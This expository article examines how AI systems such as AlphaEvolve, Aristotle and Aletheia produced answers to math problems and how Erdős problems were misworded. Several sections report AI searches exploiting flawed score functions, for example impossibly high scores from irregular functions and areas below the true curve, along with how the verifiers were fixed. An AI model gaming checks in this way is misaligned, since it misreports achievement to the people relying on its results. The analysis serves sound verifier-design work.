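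Taken literally, the scoring formula would reward long sides more than equal distances. Lower scores are better, but a regular polygon with 20 vertices would score about 42, while an exact counterexample with 20 vertices and a shortest side of 0.1 would score 100. Subtracting 1 from the error fixes this, because the counterexample then scores 0 and the regular polygon about 0.79.

The paper also defines the polygon's score as the minimum over its vertices. This makes sense if the program counts errors as negative numbers, because the minimum is then the worst vertex's score. If errors were positive, one good vertex would be enough for a good score, and placing four vertices on an arc centered on a fifth produces one.

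A problem about square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square above 1, has a similar slip. The goal is to find a large set of integers such that ab + 1 is never square-free when a and b are in the set. The printed score subtracts a point for each pair where ab + 1 is not square-free, so it penalises the pairs that the problem requires. For example, the set {7} is allowed because 7 · 7 + 1 = 50 is divisible by 25, but it would lose a point.

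Such slips may not have affected the experiments, because the search runs on the code, not its description. Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) contains the prompts and verification code for many, but not all, of the 67 problems. Anyone who rebuilds a verifier from the text alone should test it on a known good answer and a known bad one.

### Overlapping pieces in packing problems

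In a packing problem, the degenerate answer is a set of overlapping pieces. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to pack n copies of a shape into the smallest possible larger copy of that shape. AlphaEvolve had to minimize a score equal to the scale of the container plus the total area of the overlaps. They say they chose the overlap penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement has overlapping pieces.

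A penalty proportional to area cannot ensure this when the corner of one piece touches the side of another. For example, the best packing of five unit squares in a larger square has one in each corner and one in the middle, tilted by 45°, and the larger square has side 2 + 1/√2, about 2.707. If that side shrinks by ε, a corner of each outer square overlaps the middle one. Each overlap is a triangle of area ε²/2, so the total is 2ε².

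The score becomes 2.707 − ε + 2ε², which is lowest at ε = 1/4, where it is about 2.582. An arrangement with visible overlaps therefore scores better than the best legal packing. Multiplying the penalty by a large number K reduces the best ε to 1/(4K). It never reaches zero, because the gain is proportional to ε and the penalty to ε². Someone then has to remove the last overlaps by moving the pieces slightly apart and enlarging the container.

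Measuring overlap by depth instead of area avoids the problem, because depth also grows in proportion to ε. In the kissing number problem, which asks how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, two spheres whose centres are a distance d < 2 apart incur a penalty of 2 − d.

In other problems, the quantity being optimized excludes degenerate shapes without an added penalty. One problem is to place n points so that the ratio of the largest distance between them to the smallest is as low as possible. This ratio becomes very large if two points nearly coincide. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a region so that the smallest triangle they form has the largest possible area, which is zero if two points coincide or three are collinear.

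### Nearly parallel cylinders

Another problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the loss is the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs of axes. A score that counted the touching pairs would also be correct, but most small changes to the arrangement would not affect it. Georgiev and colleagues found that the continuous loss made the search faster and more successful.

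In the degenerate answers, the cylinders are almost parallel. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle between them. At an angle of 10⁻¹⁵, the numerator and denominator are largely rounding error, so the program could compute a distance of 2 between axes whose true distance is far from 2. To prevent this, the program checked that all the contacts lay inside a cube with sides of length 100.

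The problem has no such condition, and the cube also excludes some genuine contacts. For example, two axes at an angle of 0.001 radians can be 5 apart where they pass through the cube but exactly 2 apart at their closest points, about 4,600 units away, where the infinite cylinders touch.

For seven cylinders, the restriction did not stop AlphaEvolve from reaching a loss of about 10⁻²³ in two hours, which means the distances were within a few trillionths of 2. Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai had already proved that a solution exists, using about four months of computing time for one solution and a month for another. For eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve never reached a loss below 0.003.

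Counting parameters suggests the same limit. Fixing the position of the whole arrangement leaves n cylinders with 4n − 6 adjustable parameters, which must satisfy n(n − 1)/2 conditions. Seven cylinders have 22 parameters and 21 conditions, while eight have 26 and 28. The failed search adds some evidence that eight is impossible, but only for arrangements whose contacts lie in the cube.

### Nearly collinear points

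The happy ending problem is to find the smallest number of points in the plane needed to guarantee that some k of them are the corners of a convex polygon. The points must be in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line. Without that condition, the trivial answer is that no number is enough, because all the points could lie on a single line.

For k = 4, 5 and 6 the answers are 5, 9 and 17, which fit the formula 2ᵏ⁻² + 1. The formula is also a proven lower bound for every k. AlphaEvolve therefore searched for sets of that size with no convex k-gon, using the number of convex k-gons as the loss. For k = 7, the smallest open case, such a set would have 33 points.

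A program usually tests whether a corner turns left or right by computing the sign of a triangle's area. For three nearly collinear points, a rounding error can change the sign, and enough wrong signs could cause the program to miss every convex polygon in the set. Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave a score of minus infinity to any set with two points too close together or a triangle with too small an area.

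The threshold has to be low enough that some sets can pass. Any 33 points in a region of area 1 include three that form a triangle of area at most 1/31, because the polygon around the points can be cut into at least 31 triangles with corners at the points. The scale also has to be fixed. Multiplying the coordinates by 1,000 multiplies every area by a million, but the rounding errors grow with the coordinates, so the signs are no more reliable.

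This guard can exclude one drawing of a solution while allowing another. Squashing a set of points to a thousandth of its height divides every area by 1,000 but leaves every convex polygon convex, so a set that fails when squashed may pass when stretched. The guard excludes a solution entirely only if every way of stretching it leaves a very small triangle. Whole-number coordinates would let a program compute the signs exactly and reject only triples that are truly collinear.

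For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found a set of 2ᵏ⁻² points with no convex k-gon and a set of 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points with exactly one. It therefore did not improve the lower bound.

### The cost of using lattice points

The Szemerédi–Trotter problem depends even more on exact arithmetic. The goal is to find the maximum number of incidences between n points and m lines, where an incidence is a point lying on a line. This maximum is known to be within a constant factor of n^(2/3) · m^(2/3) + n + m, which is about 664 for 100 points and 100 lines.

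With a tolerance, the number of incidences could be far higher. A program that counts a point as lying on a line whenever the two are within 10⁻⁹ of each other would count 10,000 incidences if all 100 points were within 10⁻⁹ of each other and all 100 lines passed through one of them.

Georgiev and colleagues required points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so a program can check exactly whether a point lies on a line. The restriction also rules out tight clusters, since two different points with whole-number coordinates are at least 1 apart.

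The drawback is that some arrangements of points and lines do not exist on the lattice. Any arrangement with rational coordinates does, because enlarging it turns the fractions into whole numbers. But Micha Perles found an arrangement of nine points and nine lines that cannot be drawn with the same incidences using only rational coordinates.

This matters because all known arrangements with close to the maximum number of incidences come from grids in number fields, which are systems such as the numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. In the simplest case, which the lattice covers, the points form a rectangular grid and each line is chosen to pass through as many of them as possible. AlphaEvolve readily found this arrangement. A fundamentally new one might require irrational coordinates. A program can compute exactly with numbers such as a + b√2 by storing a and b separately, but the user must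 then choose the number field before the search starts.

### Trivial answers and ties

The Erdős–Gyárfás problem is to determine whether every graph in which each vertex has at least three edges contains a cycle whose length is a power of two, such as 4, 8 or 16. The three-edge minimum is the nontriviality condition. Without it, any tree would be a counterexample, since trees have no cycles.

Georgiev and colleagues penalised graphs that broke the condition and gave every other graph a negative score that depended on its number of forbidden cycles. The penalty works like the one for disconnected graphs in programs based on Wagner's method. A search on a fixed number of vertices never produces the null graph, which meets the condition vacuously.

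Before scoring, the program also deleted edges between vertices that had more than three edges each. Such a deletion never breaks the condition and can only remove cycles, so it simplifies the search without losing any counterexamples. AlphaEvolve found the same step, as well as better orders for deleting the edges. It tried graphs with up to 40 vertices but found no counterexample.

Sidorenko's conjecture is that, for any bipartite graph H, a large graph contains at least as many copies of H as a random graph with the same density of edges. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample among graphons, functions that describe the limits of large graphs by giving the probability of an edge between any two positions. A constant graphon is a trivial answer that exactly meets the conjectured bound, because it describes a random graph.

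A search for violations could easily settle on the constant graphon, because it scores better than any graphon that satisfies the inequality strictly. Georgiev and colleagues therefore penalised graphons close to constant, though the penalty would also count against any counterexample in that region. They searched the smallest unsettled case, in which H has five vertices on each side and every edge between the sides except those of a ten-edge cycle, and found no counterexample.

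In one case AlphaEvolve exposed a degenerate object in the mathematicians' own reasoning. For a polynomial whose roots z add up to zero, let ξ stand for its critical points, where its derivative is zero. The simplest part of the question was to find the smallest α for which

Σ|ξ|⁴ ≤ α · Σ|z|⁴

always holds. For polynomials of degree 5, Georgiev and colleagues expected the answer to be 3/5, or 0.6.

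Their bound would be exact only for five real roots of equal absolute value that add up to zero. Because five is odd, such roots can add up to zero only if they are all zero, and then both sides of the inequality are zero for every α. The only polynomial that seemed to confirm 0.6 was therefore degenerate.

AlphaEvolve's polynomials ruled out values of α only up to 19/35, or about 0.543. The polynomial (x − 3)²(x + 2)³ gives this value. The fourth powers of its roots (3, 3, −2, −2 and −2) sum to 210, those of its critical points (3, 1, −2 and −2) sum to 114, and 114/210 = 19/35. After the paper first appeared, Tang proved that 19/35 is enough for degree 5 and proved a similar formula for every larger odd degree.

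### Finite tests of infinite conditions

In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the score function estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates and received an impossibly high score. For example, a program that samples a function at 1,000 points misses any spike between them.

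Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed step widths, whose integrals are finite sums. This restriction also excludes the best known example for this problem, which is based on the function 1/√(1 − 4x²). That function grows without limit near x = ±1/2, so bounded step functions can only approximate it.

A problem about triangles in graphs had a different kind of loophole. It asks for the smallest possible triangle density in large graphs at each edge density. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphons, each giving one point on a chart of triangle density against edge density. The scoring program joined the points with straight lines and used the area below them as the score, with smaller areas scoring better. AlphaEvolve soon reached an area smaller than the area under the true minimum curve.

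This is because the true curve bulges upwards between certain points. At an edge density of 1/2 the smallest triangle density is 0, and at 2/3 it is 2/9. Halfway between these edge densities, a straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve chose points that gave it credit for areas no graph can reach.

Removing edges never adds triangles, and when the edge density rises by a small amount, the smallest triangle density rises by at most three times as much. To compute the corrected score, the program therefore extends a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and counts only the area below all the lines. This area is never smaller than the true one. With few points it is much too large, so the search has to spread its points well. With 100 points, the search came close to the correct curve.

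The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions, and the program worked out the largest shape that fits along it. If the program tested only the listed positions, the shape could pass through a wall while moving from one position to the next. Tao explains that the team therefore counted only the parts of the shape that they could prove stay inside the corridor at all times.

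Such a conservative score understates the result slightly. In a three-dimensional version, the program proved that the best sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, while the estimated volume is 1.84. The loss was acceptable because the proven bound still exceeds the volume of the better of the two earlier designs, which is about 1.77. For the original problem, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known optimum.

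### From approximate to exact answers

Tao recommends exact or interval arithmetic for verifiers. Interval arithmetic stores each number as a range that is certain to contain it, so a test passes only if it holds for the whole range. Both methods are slower than ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the verifier can check fewer candidates in the same time. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point verifier that could accept invalid answers with a slower, more reliable one that used rational arithmetic.

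One can also search with approximate numbers and prove the result afterwards. AlphaEvolve used this approach to raise the lower bound for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Once the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, a simple mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. The clusters in the polygon problem can have equally small errors, but no such argument applies to them. Making their distances exactly equal may be impossible, and if it is possible, it would require moving the points much farther than one would expect from such small errors.

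Some of the study's results still lack such a proof. A spherical t-design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average as it has over the whole sphere. AlphaEvolve found candidates with 198 points for t = 19 and 234 points for t = 21, fewer than the best known designs have. The program accepted them because their error was below 10⁻⁸. Georgiev and colleagues describe them as high-precision candidates and leave it to future work to certify with rigorous arithmetic that exact designs lie nearby.

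Discrete objects, such as the Latin squares in Bérczi's experiments, need no tolerance because a program can check them exactly. Bérczi still lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the tasks left to the mathematician.

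## Two Erdős problems whose wording allowed easy answers

The wording of two other Erdős problems allowed answers that were much easier than mathematicians expected. Lean checked the proofs of these answers exactly, whereas in the polygon problem Erdős's question was sound but the verifier was too lenient.

Both problems are on the Erdős Problems website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom started the site in 2023 to keep track of the questions scattered through Paul Erdős's papers and letters. By August 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. When Erdős had stated a problem ambiguously, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open-source library that restates many of these problems in Lean. Because the library keeps changing, *Formal Conjectures*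 (2026) also provides frozen subsets, which let researchers compare AI systems on the same statements but also preserve any mistakes in them.

### Problem 124 and Brown's criterion

Problem 124 concerns a set of different bases d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, for which the sum of the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) is at least 1. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of r numbers, where the i-th number has only the digits 0 and 1 in base dᵢ.

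The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For example, 581 = 121 + 68 + 392, and these three numbers are 11111 in base 3, 1010 in base 4 and 1100 in base 7.

The minimum base of 3 excludes a trivial case. Base 2 alone would meet the condition on the fractions, because 1/(2 − 1) = 1. Every integer also has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 2, so the answer would be immediate.

A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base d is a sum of different powers of d. One can therefore list the powers of all the bases together and ask which integers are sums of entries from the list. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. It has three 1s because the zeroth power of every base is 1.

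Brown's criterion applies to any infinite list of positive integers in increasing order, with repeats allowed. If the list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive integer is a sum of entries, each used at most once. To see why, suppose that the entries so far add up to S and that every integer from 0 to S is a sum of some of them. Adding the next entry x to each of these sums gives every integer from x to x + S. Since x is at most S + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges. Recent work such as *Deletion thresholds and exponential examples for complete sequences* (2026) still cites Brown's 1961 note on the criterion.

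To apply the criterion to Problem 124, let x be any power in the list greater than 1. For each base d, let dᵐ be the largest power below x, so that dᵐ⁺¹ is at least x. The powers of d below x add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ = (dᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Over all the bases, the powers below x add up to at least (x − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1). That sum is at least 1, so the powers add up to at least x − 1, as Brown's criterion requires. This result is stronger than required, since it covers every positive integer and not just the large ones.

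The condition on the fractions is also necessary. Bases 3 and 4 alone give 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The powers of 3 below 243 add up to 121 and those of 4 add up to 85, for a total of 206. The next powers are 243 and 256, so no integer from 207 to 242 is a sum. A power of 3 and a power of 4 come this close together infinitely often, each time leaving a gap below them. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* credits the general observation to Carl Pomerance.

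### What changes without the units

The library's page for Problem 124 has two versions of the question. Erdős alone posed the version above in 1997. The harder one comes from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996). It fixes a whole number k of at least 1 and allows only the powers dᵏ, dᵏ⁺¹ and so on, which removes the 1s from the list. It also requires that the bases have no common factor.

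The second condition is needed only when the 1s are excluded. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the condition on the fractions, which add up to about 1.05. But without the 1s, every entry in their list is a multiple of 3, so every sum is too. The proof above covers these bases when the 1s are included.

Even when k is 1, removing the units breaks the proof. Each base's total drops by 1, so with r bases the guarantee falls from x − 1 to x − 1 − r. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list now starts 3, 4, 7, 9, and the integers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 have no representation. A check of the integers up to one million finds 37 exceptions, the largest being 581. The representation of 581 given earlier uses a 1.

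Proving that no exceptions lie beyond a million takes more than Brown's criterion. From 582 onwards the sums form an unbroken run, and each new power x extends the run as long as the smaller powers add up to at least x + 1,163. Their exact total is

x − 4 + (A − x)/2 + (B − x)/3 + (C − x)/6,

where A, B and C are the first powers of 3, 4 and 7 that are not below x. If all three were close together, the last three terms would be small and the total could be too low. The margin is already thin at x = 4⁷ = 16,384, because 7⁵ = 16,807 and 3⁹ = 19,683 follow soon after. The smaller powers add up to 18,100 there, which is 1,716 more than x. A proof has to show that large powers of 3, 4 and 7 never crowd together so closely that the run stops growing. The easier version avoids this difficulty because Brown's criterion needs no surplus at all.

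Google DeepMind credits Burr and colleagues with a proof for these three bases. The library's description of that result does not exclude the units, but if they were allowed, the result would follow directly from Brown's criterion.

### How the solution to Problem 124 was reported

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI prover made by the start-up Harmonic. Aristotle produced a Lean proof of the version with the units. On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) reported in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, that Aristotle had proved the problem "all by itself" and asked whether this was a big deal. Other posts said the problem had been open for 30 years.

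Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician active in the Lean community, replied that two checks had to come first. Someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm that the Lean statement matched Erdős's question, and someone had to check that the literature did not already contain a solution.

Bloom joined the thread about three hours after the first message. He confirmed that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. But he said the proof was short, at the level of a competition problem, and appeared to have no bearing on the harder version in the 1996 paper. He also objected to "open for 30 years" because he doubted anyone had seriously tried the problem. Erdős had asked the easier version in two fairly obscure problem collections, and Bloom himself had copied it onto the site without pursuing it further.

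Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved a version of the problem, but not the main one. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's library still listed the harder version as a conjecture with no solver named, and no proof seems to have appeared since.

Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly. Burr's review of the 1996 paper for Zentralblatt MATH gives this some support. Burr explains that the paper carries over an earlier question about products aˢbᵗ of powers of two numbers with no common factor. In the earlier result, the products still produce every large integer however large the starting exponents are. A version for pure powers that always starts at the zeroth power would lose that feature.

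The 1997 wording also gives a reason to doubt that Erdős forgot to exclude the units. It omits the condition on common factors too. If he had meant to exclude the units but not common factors, his conjecture would be false, as the multiples of 3 show. With the units allowed, it is true as written. Erdős died in 1996 and cannot be asked what he intended, but Bloom takes the 1996 paper's omission of the easy argument as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it.

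### Problem 728 and an identity

Problem 728 is about factorials. In the form the website first gave, it asks for integers a, b and n, with a and b at least εn for some small fixed ε, such that

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

and a + b > n + C log n. The logarithm is natural. The interesting quantity is the gap a + b − n, which this section calls k.

The expression C log n comes from an older problem without the factor k! on the right. If a! · b! divides n!, then counting factors of 2 shows that k cannot be much larger than log n. The exponent of 2 in m! is m minus the number of 1s in the binary form of m, so k is at most the number of binary 1s in a plus the number in b, minus the number in n. A number up to n has at most about log n/log 2 binary digits, so k is at most about twice that. Putting k! on the right adds nearly k further factors of 2, which removes this restriction. Problem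 728 therefore asks whether the extra factor lets k grow beyond any fixed multiple of log n.

As worded, the problem has a trivial answer that uses no property of factorials. If a = n, then a + b − n = b, and both sides equal n! · b!. If b = n as well, the gap a + b − n is n, which is larger than C log n for every large enough n.

Small values of C give another unwanted answer. Sothanaphan (2025, a misprint for 2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that Erdős had already shown the logarithmic bound in the older problem to be sharp up to a constant. Suitable triples therefore exist for small C even without the factor k!, so a solver who chose a small C would add nothing new. The question is interesting only if C can be arbitrarily large.

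The triple a = 7, b = 4 and n = 8 is a small example with a less than n. Its gap is 3, and 7! · 4! = 120,960 divides 8! · 3! = 241,920.

### Two ways to repair Problem 728

One repair requires both a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n. This excludes a = n. Sothanaphan notes that it also excludes a second easy family, in which a and b are far larger than n. With n = 1, for instance, a = 2 and b = 3 work, because 2! · 3! = 12 divides 1! · 4! = 24.

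Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* uses a different repair. It keeps the lower limit εn on a and b and requires the gap to lie between C log n and C′ log n, for every choice of positive constants C < C′. If a = n, the gap equals b, which cannot be both larger than εn and smaller than C′ log n once n is large.

It is still possible for some small n. Take ε = 0.01, C = 1, C′ = 2 and n = 100, so that the gap must lie between 4.6 and 9.2. The triple with a = 100 and b = 5 satisfies every condition, and both sides are 100! · 5!. The Lean statement requires only one triple for each pair of constants, so this identity settles the pair C = 1, C′ = 2, but it cannot settle all pairs. With the same ε and constants 0.1 and 0.2, b would have to be larger than 0.01n and smaller than 0.2 log n, which is possible only if n is below 90. For those n, 0.2 log n is less than 1, so no such b exists. Requiring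 infinitely many triples for each pair would exclude the identity completely.

The lower limit on a and b is essential to this repair. Sothanaphan's main theorem omits it and states only that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ there are infinitely many triples with the required divisibility and a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. As printed, the theorem is trivial, because one can take any large n, set a = n and let b be an integer between the two bounds. The proof gives much more than the theorem states, and Sothanaphan points out that its a and b are extremely close to n/2.

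| Conditions | a = b = n | a = n, b between C log n and C′ log n | a and b near n/2, same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording: a, b ≥ εn; gap above C log n | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| First wording with the cap a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| a, b > εn; gap between C log n and C′ log n | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n only | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |

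The table is for large n. (In the last row, C₁ and C₂ take the place of C and C′.)

Only one of the two successful repairs allows much larger gaps. Tao observed that the method in Sothanaphan's write-up works for gaps up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually exceeds every multiple of log n. Triples with gaps of that size satisfy the cap but violate the upper bound C′ log n, so the cap is better suited to asking how large the gap can get. The two-sided bound is suited to asking whether every multiple of log n is possible.

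### The proof from January 2026

By 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model. Ten days earlier Barreto had announced an AI solution to Problem 333, but within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in 1977. This time nobody found an earlier solution. Barreto used Aristotle to turn GPT-5.2 Pro's argument into a Lean proof, and Sothanaphan, a software engineer, had ChatGPT write an informal version of the Lean proof.

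The construction sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, with k close to a chosen multiple of log m. Dividing out the common factorials turns the condition into a statement about binomial coefficients:

(m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m).

In the small example above, m = 4 and k = 3, and 35 divides 70.

The proof compares the two sides one prime at a time. The exponent of a prime p in the left side is at most its largest exponent in any one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k. By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of p in the right side is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, when m = 4 and p = 5, the sum 4 + 4 is written 13 in base 5, with one carry, and the right side is 70, which is divisible by 5 exactly once.

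Primes p above 2k cause no trouble. If pʲ divides m + i for some i from 1 to k, then m is just below a multiple of pʲ, so its last j digits in base p all exceed p/2. Doubling m therefore produces at least j carries.

For primes p up to 2k, the proof counts the unsuitable values of m between M and 2M, where M is large. About half the base-p digits of a typical m are large enough to force a carry, so most values of m have at least on the order of log M/log log M carries for each p. The highest power of p dividing one of m + 1, …, m + k usually has a much smaller exponent, of order log log M at most. The values of m that fail for at least one prime do not fill the whole range, so some m works for all these primes. M can be arbitrarily large, so there are infinitely many such triples.

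Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem on the site "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". Tao wrote, a little more cautiously, that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", after feedback on a first attempt, and in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it.

The AI proof used a known method. Pomerance had used the same tools, Kummer's theorem and the idea that the digits of n behave as if they were random, to prove that, for each fixed k, n + k divides (2n choose n) for almost all n. Sothanaphan notes that the AI proof differs in letting k grow with log n and in handling a whole binomial coefficient instead of one factor. These changes were modest, since Pomerance later showed in a short note that the methods of his 2014 paper also solve Problem 728. The AI proof was still the first to address the problem explicitly, partly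 because the original wording had been faulty.

### Problems that needed a more precise word

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures. The agent solved nine, but for two of these it first proved a result about the wrong kind of density, and the statement had to be changed.

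The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the integers up to N that belong to it. Some sets have no such limit. For the integers whose first decimal digit is 1, the share keeps moving between 1/9 and 5/9. These two values are the set's lower and upper density, which every set has. A conjecture that a set has positive natural density can therefore fail only because the share has no limit, even if it never falls below 1/9.

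Problem 125 concerns sums of two numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. These sums miss infinitely many integers, including all those from 207 to 242. The problem asks whether the sums still have positive density. After the agent found a proof for natural density, the website's wording was changed to "lower density", and the agent solved that version too, proving that the lower density is zero. The proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4, which also causes the gaps.

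The answer to the first part of Problem 741 depends on which kind of density is meant. It asks whether a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density can be split into two parts that each have the same property. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), report that the agent disproved this for natural density and proved it for upper density, while the lower density case remains open. The website now marks the problem as solved.

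For their 492 conjectures about integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to first prove that the Lean definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. This test can catch an incorrect definition, but it would not have helped with Problems 124 and 728, where the definitions were correct but the conditions were too weak.

### Does an answer to the stated problem count?

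The case for counting such answers is strongest for Problem 124. Aristotle proved a statement that Erdős had published as a question, and no one had recorded a proof in nearly 30 years. Together with Pomerance's observation, the proof shows that for finite sets of bases with the units allowed, every large integer is a sum of the required kind exactly when the fractions add up to at least 1. That is a reasonable small theorem, though much easier than the 1996 conjecture. The attempt also showed readers of the website that the two versions differ greatly in difficulty.

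The identity for Problem 728 has no comparable value. It gives no information about divisibility, and its only use was to show that the wording needed repair. Counting it as a solution would reward the solver for an omission in the text. The same applies to the printed form of Sothanaphan's theorem, so a reader has to look at the construction to see what the AI system achieved.

Those who regard only the intended problem as interesting still have to determine what the author intended. For Problem 728, the history of the logarithmic bound makes this fairly clear, but even there other people reconstructed the question after Erdős's death. For Problem 124, the evidence is mixed. If the wording is repaired after the problem is solved, critics may also choose whichever version remains unsolved. A living author can prevent this by saying which version they meant. When the agent in Tsoukalas and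 colleagues' study solved a problem from Ben Green's list for real-valued functions, Green told the researchers he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then produced a likely counterexample to the complex-valued version, and the agent proved that the counterexample was correct.

Joseph Myers argued in the thread on Problem 124 that there is no clear line between solved and unsolved problems. A problem's literal statement may be much easier to settle than the intended one, and someone can then reword it to rule out the easy argument while keeping the idea. The most accurate record lists the versions separately, as Google DeepMind's library does for Problem 124, because a single label of "solved" or "open" would be wrong for one of them.

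A benchmark has to choose one version of each problem in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open Erdős problems for theirs. Where a problem contained several possible questions, Bloom picked the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. An AI system gets no credit for settling an easier reading, even a legitimate one, but the choice of version no longer depends on what the system proves.

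## Google DeepMind's test of 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave an AI agent all 700 problems that the Erdős Problems website then listed as open. Mathematicians graded the most promising answers and judged 63 of them correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The mismatch seen in Problems 124 and 728 was therefore common among the correct answers.

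### How the test worked

The agent, Aletheia, uses Google's Gemini Deep Think model and writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that their team could not have graded answers to all 700 problems, so Aletheia includes a verifier that checks whether the proofs are sound. Between 2 and 9 December, the agent attempted every problem and returned 212 potentially correct answers.

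People then graded these answers in two rounds. In the first, mathematicians who mostly did not specialise in the relevant areas quickly discarded bad answers, accepting that some of their judgments would be unreliable. Specialists then graded the remaining 27 candidates, consulting outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

| Outcome | Number | Share of definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
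| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Potentially correct, according to the verifier | 212 | |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 | |
| Definite verdict | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

Since 63 answers were technically correct, the first round must have set aside at least 36 of them, presumably because they obviously answered the wrong question. Aletheia's verifier could not be expected to reject such answers, because a sound proof of the wrong statement contains no error and the verifier presumably interpreted the problem the same way as the rest of the agent.

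Of the 13 meaningfully correct answers, eight were to problems that mathematicians had already solved. Aletheia cited the existing solution for five of these and produced an argument for the other three, for which the team later found earlier solutions. The remaining five answers seemed to be new, but only two, to Problems 652 and 1051, settled the whole problem. Feng and colleagues estimate that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. They had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched the literature.

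*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, points out that Aletheia's 13 results include solutions found in the literature, and that nobody independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The results therefore don't show that Aletheia solved 13 out of 700 open problems.

The 50 answers to unintended problems make up 79% of the correct answers but correspond to only 7% of the problems attempted, so the test does not show that most Erdős problems are badly worded. If misreading a problem often makes it easier, misread problems will be overrepresented among the agent's successes, because it fails at most hard problems. The total number of misreadings could be much higher than 50, because the team did not grade the 488 answers that the verifier rejected.

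The longest part of the project was determining whether a correct answer was new and whether it addressed the intended problem. The team planned to propose revised wording for the 50 problems.

### Definitions that Aletheia did not have

Feng and colleagues attribute most of the misreadings to terms with more than one accepted meaning, such as convolution and completeness. Bloom's website explains which meanings it uses, but Aletheia received the problems without these explanations.

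A convolution combines two functions f and g on the positive integers into a third, f ∗ g. Its value at n is the sum of f(a) · g(b) over certain pairs of positive integers a and b. In an additive convolution these are the pairs with a + b = n, and in a Dirichlet convolution they are the pairs with ab = n. If f and g are both 1 everywhere, the additive convolution at 6 is 5, because five ordered pairs have sum 6. The Dirichlet convolution at 6 is 4, because four ordered pairs have product 6.

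Suppose a solver made this mistake with Problem 28, a well-known conjecture of Erdős and Turán that was still open in August 2026. It says that if every large enough integer is a sum of two members of a set A of natural numbers, then the number of ways to write an integer n as such a sum is unbounded as n varies. If f is 1 on the members of A and 0 elsewhere, this number is (f ∗ f)(n), where ∗ is additive convolution.

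With the Dirichlet convolution, the question is about products of two members instead, and a standard random construction shows that the answer is no. The construction includes each integer m in A with probability about C√(log m/m), where C is a large constant. Almost surely, every large integer is then a sum of two members, but no large integer is a product of two members in more than a few ways. A solver who used this reading would have a correct proof that seemed to refute a famous conjecture.

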